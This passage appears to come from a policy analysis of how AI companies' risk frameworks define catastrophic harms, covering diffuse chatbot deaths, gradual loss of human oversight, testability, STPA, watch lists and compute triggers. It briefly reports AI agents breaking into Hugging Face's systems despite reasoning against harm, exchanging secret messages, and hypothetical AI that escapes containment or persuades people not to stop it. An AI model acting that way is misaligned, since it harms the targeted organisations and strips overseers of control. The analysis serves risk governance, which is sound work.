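
Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 million people use a chatbot and that it contributes to 100 suicides among them in a year. California's law counts more than 50 deaths as a catastrophe only if they occur in a single incident, so it would exclude these 100 separate deaths. Health statistics wouldn't reveal them either. If about 50,000 of the users would have taken their own lives anyway, chance alone could change the total by a couple of hundred from one year to the next.

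Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people, from individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying. They credit the distinction to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, and say that democratic governments have used both measures. Lists of AI catastrophes mostly reflect societal risk, so they miss the chatbot deaths.

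A regulator who used individual risk would still have to measure it for the people most at risk. Averaged across all 500 million users, the risk of death is 1 in 5 million a year, below the 1 in a million that British nuclear regulators regard as broadly acceptable. But if all the deaths are among 500,000 users in acute distress, the risk to that group is 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the level those regulators regard as unacceptable.

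A gradual loss of human influence may not involve any deaths to count. Meta describes how it could happen inside an organisation that builds AI into more and more of its operations. The output becomes too much for people to supervise, so they rely on other AI systems to check it, and their own skills fade. Nobody decides to give up control, but when the systems malfunction, people can't step in effectively.

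Meta's criterion doesn't strictly exclude this, because a slow harm can qualify if nobody can reverse it. But people can reverse dependence for most of the time it is building up. For example, a hospital can retrain doctors who have stopped reading scans themselves, but not quickly enough to help if the software has already failed. A company that doesn't treat the harm as a catastrophe until it is irremediable will act too late to prevent it.

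Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, makes a similar objection about persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025. He accepts that a company can leave out harms that people could deal with after they start. But he worries that a sufficiently persuasive AI system could convince people not to stop it, so a harm that looks reversible would not be.

### Whether a red line has to be testable

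Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a first draft in November 2024 that covered only abilities malicious people could exploit. They added harms from ordinary use after an online workshop and comments by email. They now argue that developers neglect the hazards of systems already in use by focusing on advanced and "at times futuristic" capabilities. They think the most likely insidious harm is the cumulative effect of AI in critical areas, through discrimination or the automation of work.

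Meta replies that its criteria make the framework "implementable" and let it base decisions on evidence. This argument has considerable merit, because if nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold won't make anyone add a safeguard, and a company can always claim its model hasn't crossed it.

The Berkeley group suggests measuring discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, and notes that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. If a bank's AI system approves 60 percent of loan applications from one group and 45 percent from another, the ratio is 0.75, outside that range. The harm is slow and spread across many people, but an auditor with the bank's records can calculate the ratio in an afternoon, which is easier than estimating how much a model would help a bioterrorist.

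The proposed threshold for job losses is much harder to apply. A system crosses it if it can displace a substantial number of jobs where no measures such as a basic income are in place, leaving large groups with no means to live. The result depends on what the government does, so the same model could cross the threshold in one country but not in another, and a developer can't settle the question with a test before release.

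Testability is a good reason to leave out the threshold for jobs, but not to leave out discrimination. Whether a harm can be measured also depends on who has paid for research into measuring it. A company can keep a harm off its list indefinitely by never funding a test, because the rule sets no deadline for doing so.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object on different grounds. They argue that passing a capability test doesn't establish that a system is safe, because safety depends on what people use it for. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and have no certificate for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, an army can learn little from a model's score on puzzles about whether the model can help select targets without killing civilians. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that AI companies decide for themselves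 how much risk is acceptable. Starr thought technologists should estimate the risk and let society decide whether to accept it.

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed many of the abilities that AI companies worry about as speculative. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, which weakens that part of their argument. But the Hugging Face break-in also supports their point about context. The danger came from the models' skill at hacking and from the setting, in which their refusals had been weakened and their isolation failed.

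Certifying each use also misses some harms. It suits an army or a hospital that wants to deploy a system for a known purpose, but criminals won't seek certification, so a developer still needs to know what its model could help them do.

### Working back from losses

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method safety engineers use for dangers that don't begin with a broken part or an attacker. In one example, car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because nobody could drive the rental cars off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Every component worked as designed, but the ferries' movement triggered the device.

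Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted the method to AI and tried it on three systems, including one that adjusts insulin doses. The table applies their steps to the chatbot, with invented details:

| Step | What the analysts do | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Name losses and hazards | List what people could lose and the conditions that could lead to it | A user could lose their life. The hazard is a long conversation in which the chatbot keeps agreeing with someone in crisis |
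| Draw the controls | Show who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they get | A filter checks the chatbot's replies. Staff write the filter's rules and see a monthly count of blocked messages |
| Find unsafe actions | Ask how each control could cause harm by acting, failing to act or acting at the wrong time | The filter never interrupts the conversation, or interrupts after the user has made a plan |
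| Explain how they could happen | Look for missing feedback, mistaken assumptions and bad rules | The filter checks messages one at a time, and no single message looks dangerous |

The company now has a specific requirement to assess whole conversations. A test of the model's abilities would probably not have led to this requirement, because the weakness lies in how the model, the filter and the staff work together. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

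Leveson and Thomas write that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in a system's development. This is fair for unknown routes to a harm, but someone still has to name the loss at the start, so the method helps most with listed harms whose causes nobody is tracking. It does make the list longer, because Rismani and colleagues count the violation of anything a stakeholder values as a loss, not just death and damage. The software foundation Eclipse, in its guide to the method, repeats the handbook's advice to write down any losses the team has chosen to exclude, which would let an outsider tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

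The wide definition makes the analysis harder. People disagree about which effects of AI are harmful, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft shouldn't crash, so the analysts first have to settle whose values count. The work is also slow. For the insulin system, the lead analyst met the researchers every month for eight months. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, and its developer doesn't know them all.

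Analysing something the developer controls is more practical. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company that lets an AI agent write its code. They based this company on published frameworks, laws and other public sources. In these sources, they found a named decision-maker who could temporarily expand an AI system's use before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. They also could not find who was responsible for reporting incidents. They stress that companies may have such people and not disclose them.

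They chose these methods because older ones, such as fault trees, look for a clear event that sets off the accident. There may be no such event if staff gradually stop reading the agent's code carefully. One of the chosen methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. Their analysis also gives no probabilities, so a company can use it to find what to fix but not to estimate how much risk would remain. It is therefore a poor basis for a threshold, though inspectors could use it to decide what to ask.

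### Watch lists and near misses

A developer can also keep a list of dangers that it is studying but can't yet test for properly. Meta's list includes robots and other physical systems acting on their own, AI systems that escape containment, and the gradual loss of human oversight. Meta has already sketched a test for physical systems. If a model can't fly a drone from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture in a simple simulation, Meta might conclude that the model couldn't do so in reality.

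An entry on a watch list commits the company to research but doesn't trigger safeguards. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy from its tracked risks to its research topics in April 2025. Fifteen months later, when OpenAI's agents spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems, its main framework still had no threshold for autonomy. A watch list would be more useful if each entry had a deadline for the company to either produce a test or adopt a precaution without one.

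OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, listed "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody had identified, beside hacking and weapons. The second version dropped the category, and Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI will now deal with such dangers only once they become known. He had once tried to rate GPT-4 Turbo in every category on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave it 2.2 for unknown unknowns, slightly higher than for any named danger. The category was hard to use because a rating like his was a guess and didn't point to any particular safeguard.

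Meta's framework keeps part of the same idea. Its definition of a critical model mentions "novel catastrophic risks" whose likelihood or severity Meta can't adequately characterise. Read literally, however, the phrase applies only to a model that would also uniquely enable one of the scenarios on Meta's list.

Incidents and near misses are a better source of new entries because they actually happened. Meta uses them, along with user feedback, to look for new threat scenarios. The secret messages that OpenAI's staff noticed weeks before the Hugging Face break-in were one such near miss.

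Reports work less well for slow harms. A chatbot company may hear about a death from the family, but a profession loses a skill gradually, so no single event prompts anyone to file a report. To notice the loss, someone would have to measure the skill regularly, for example by asking doctors each year to read a set of scans without AI.

### Triggers that name no harm

Some triggers don't require anyone to predict a harm. Meta's framework, for example, covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. But Meta then tests the model for the outcomes on its list. A company can use a compute trigger to choose which models to examine, but not to decide what to look for. The trigger would also have missed the modified drug-discovery model if that model needed far less computing power, as is likely.

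The pace of AI progress is a broader warning sign. Anterola and colleagues based their limit for automated research on it because faster research could worsen several dangers at once, including loss of control and the concentration of power. They measure progress, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it, so they don't have to decide which danger is most likely.

Meta checks for an acceleration by looking at new benchmarks in several fields, such as mathematics, science and work by AI agents. It counts progress as substantially faster if models reach the top of new benchmarks in each field within six months of publication, and do so for at least two recent benchmarks per field within 18 months. The result depends partly on how hard benchmark writers make their tests. Models will reach the top of easy ones quickly even at the usual pace of progress, and very hard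 ones could hide a real acceleration.

Such triggers can also go off late. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time, about four weeks, and that this pace lasts for several months. Mowshowitz calculates that at least three generations would have passed before OpenAI knew it had crossed the line, and probably four, since each new model could speed up work on the next. OpenAI's other sign, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, is meant to come earlier, but he thinks it would also come very late.

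A company that knows only that progress has sped up can't choose a filter for a particular danger, but it can still slow down, restrict access, watch its systems more closely and search for new hazards. These precautions are worthwhile but hard to maintain for long without a specific reason.

Another option is to set stricter limits to allow for harms that nobody has listed. Raman and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, recommend a stricter limit when an assessment covers fewer kinds of harm. In the earlier hospital example, the limit was five added deaths a year. If the assessors believed their scenarios covered only half of the likely harm, they would limit the deaths from those scenarios to 2.5 a year. Nobody knows the true share, but even a rough allowance is better than assuming the list is complete.

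### Red lines for a model's priorities

Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, argues that no list of forbidden cases can be complete, because a dangerous request can take endless forms and developers tend to add a rule only after someone has found the gap. The argument is strong against lists of banned answers, and it applies to threat scenarios too. It is weaker against forbidden outcomes, because a single entry such as "an attack that kills thousands" covers any number of variations.

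Lee would instead draw lines around a model's priorities. One test makes a model choose between options that favour different values, such as security and personal freedom. Ten values make 45 pairs, and each pair appears in 420 combinations of profession, severity and time frame, which makes 18,900 questions. Two similar tests cover the kinds of evidence and the sources that the model relies on. Lee then looks for 27 warning signs. One is choosing security in at least 95 percent of the questions that offer it. Of the seven models tested, only GPT-5 nano did so, at 96.6 percent.

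Anyone with access to a model can repeat the method at little expense, so it could help decide which models need closer examination. But it has serious weaknesses as a red line. Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these rankings predict how a model behaves when it writes freely. In the Hugging Face break-in, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and then went ahead, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

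Lee also set the warning levels using the same seven models, and "abnormal" mostly means unlike the others. If every model had the same dangerous priority, that priority would count as normal. The test might also miss the chatbot, because a model could rank kindness near the top in thousands of separate choices and still fail a desperate person over weeks of conversation. The 27 signs are also a list, limited to the values, evidence and sources Lee thought to ask about.
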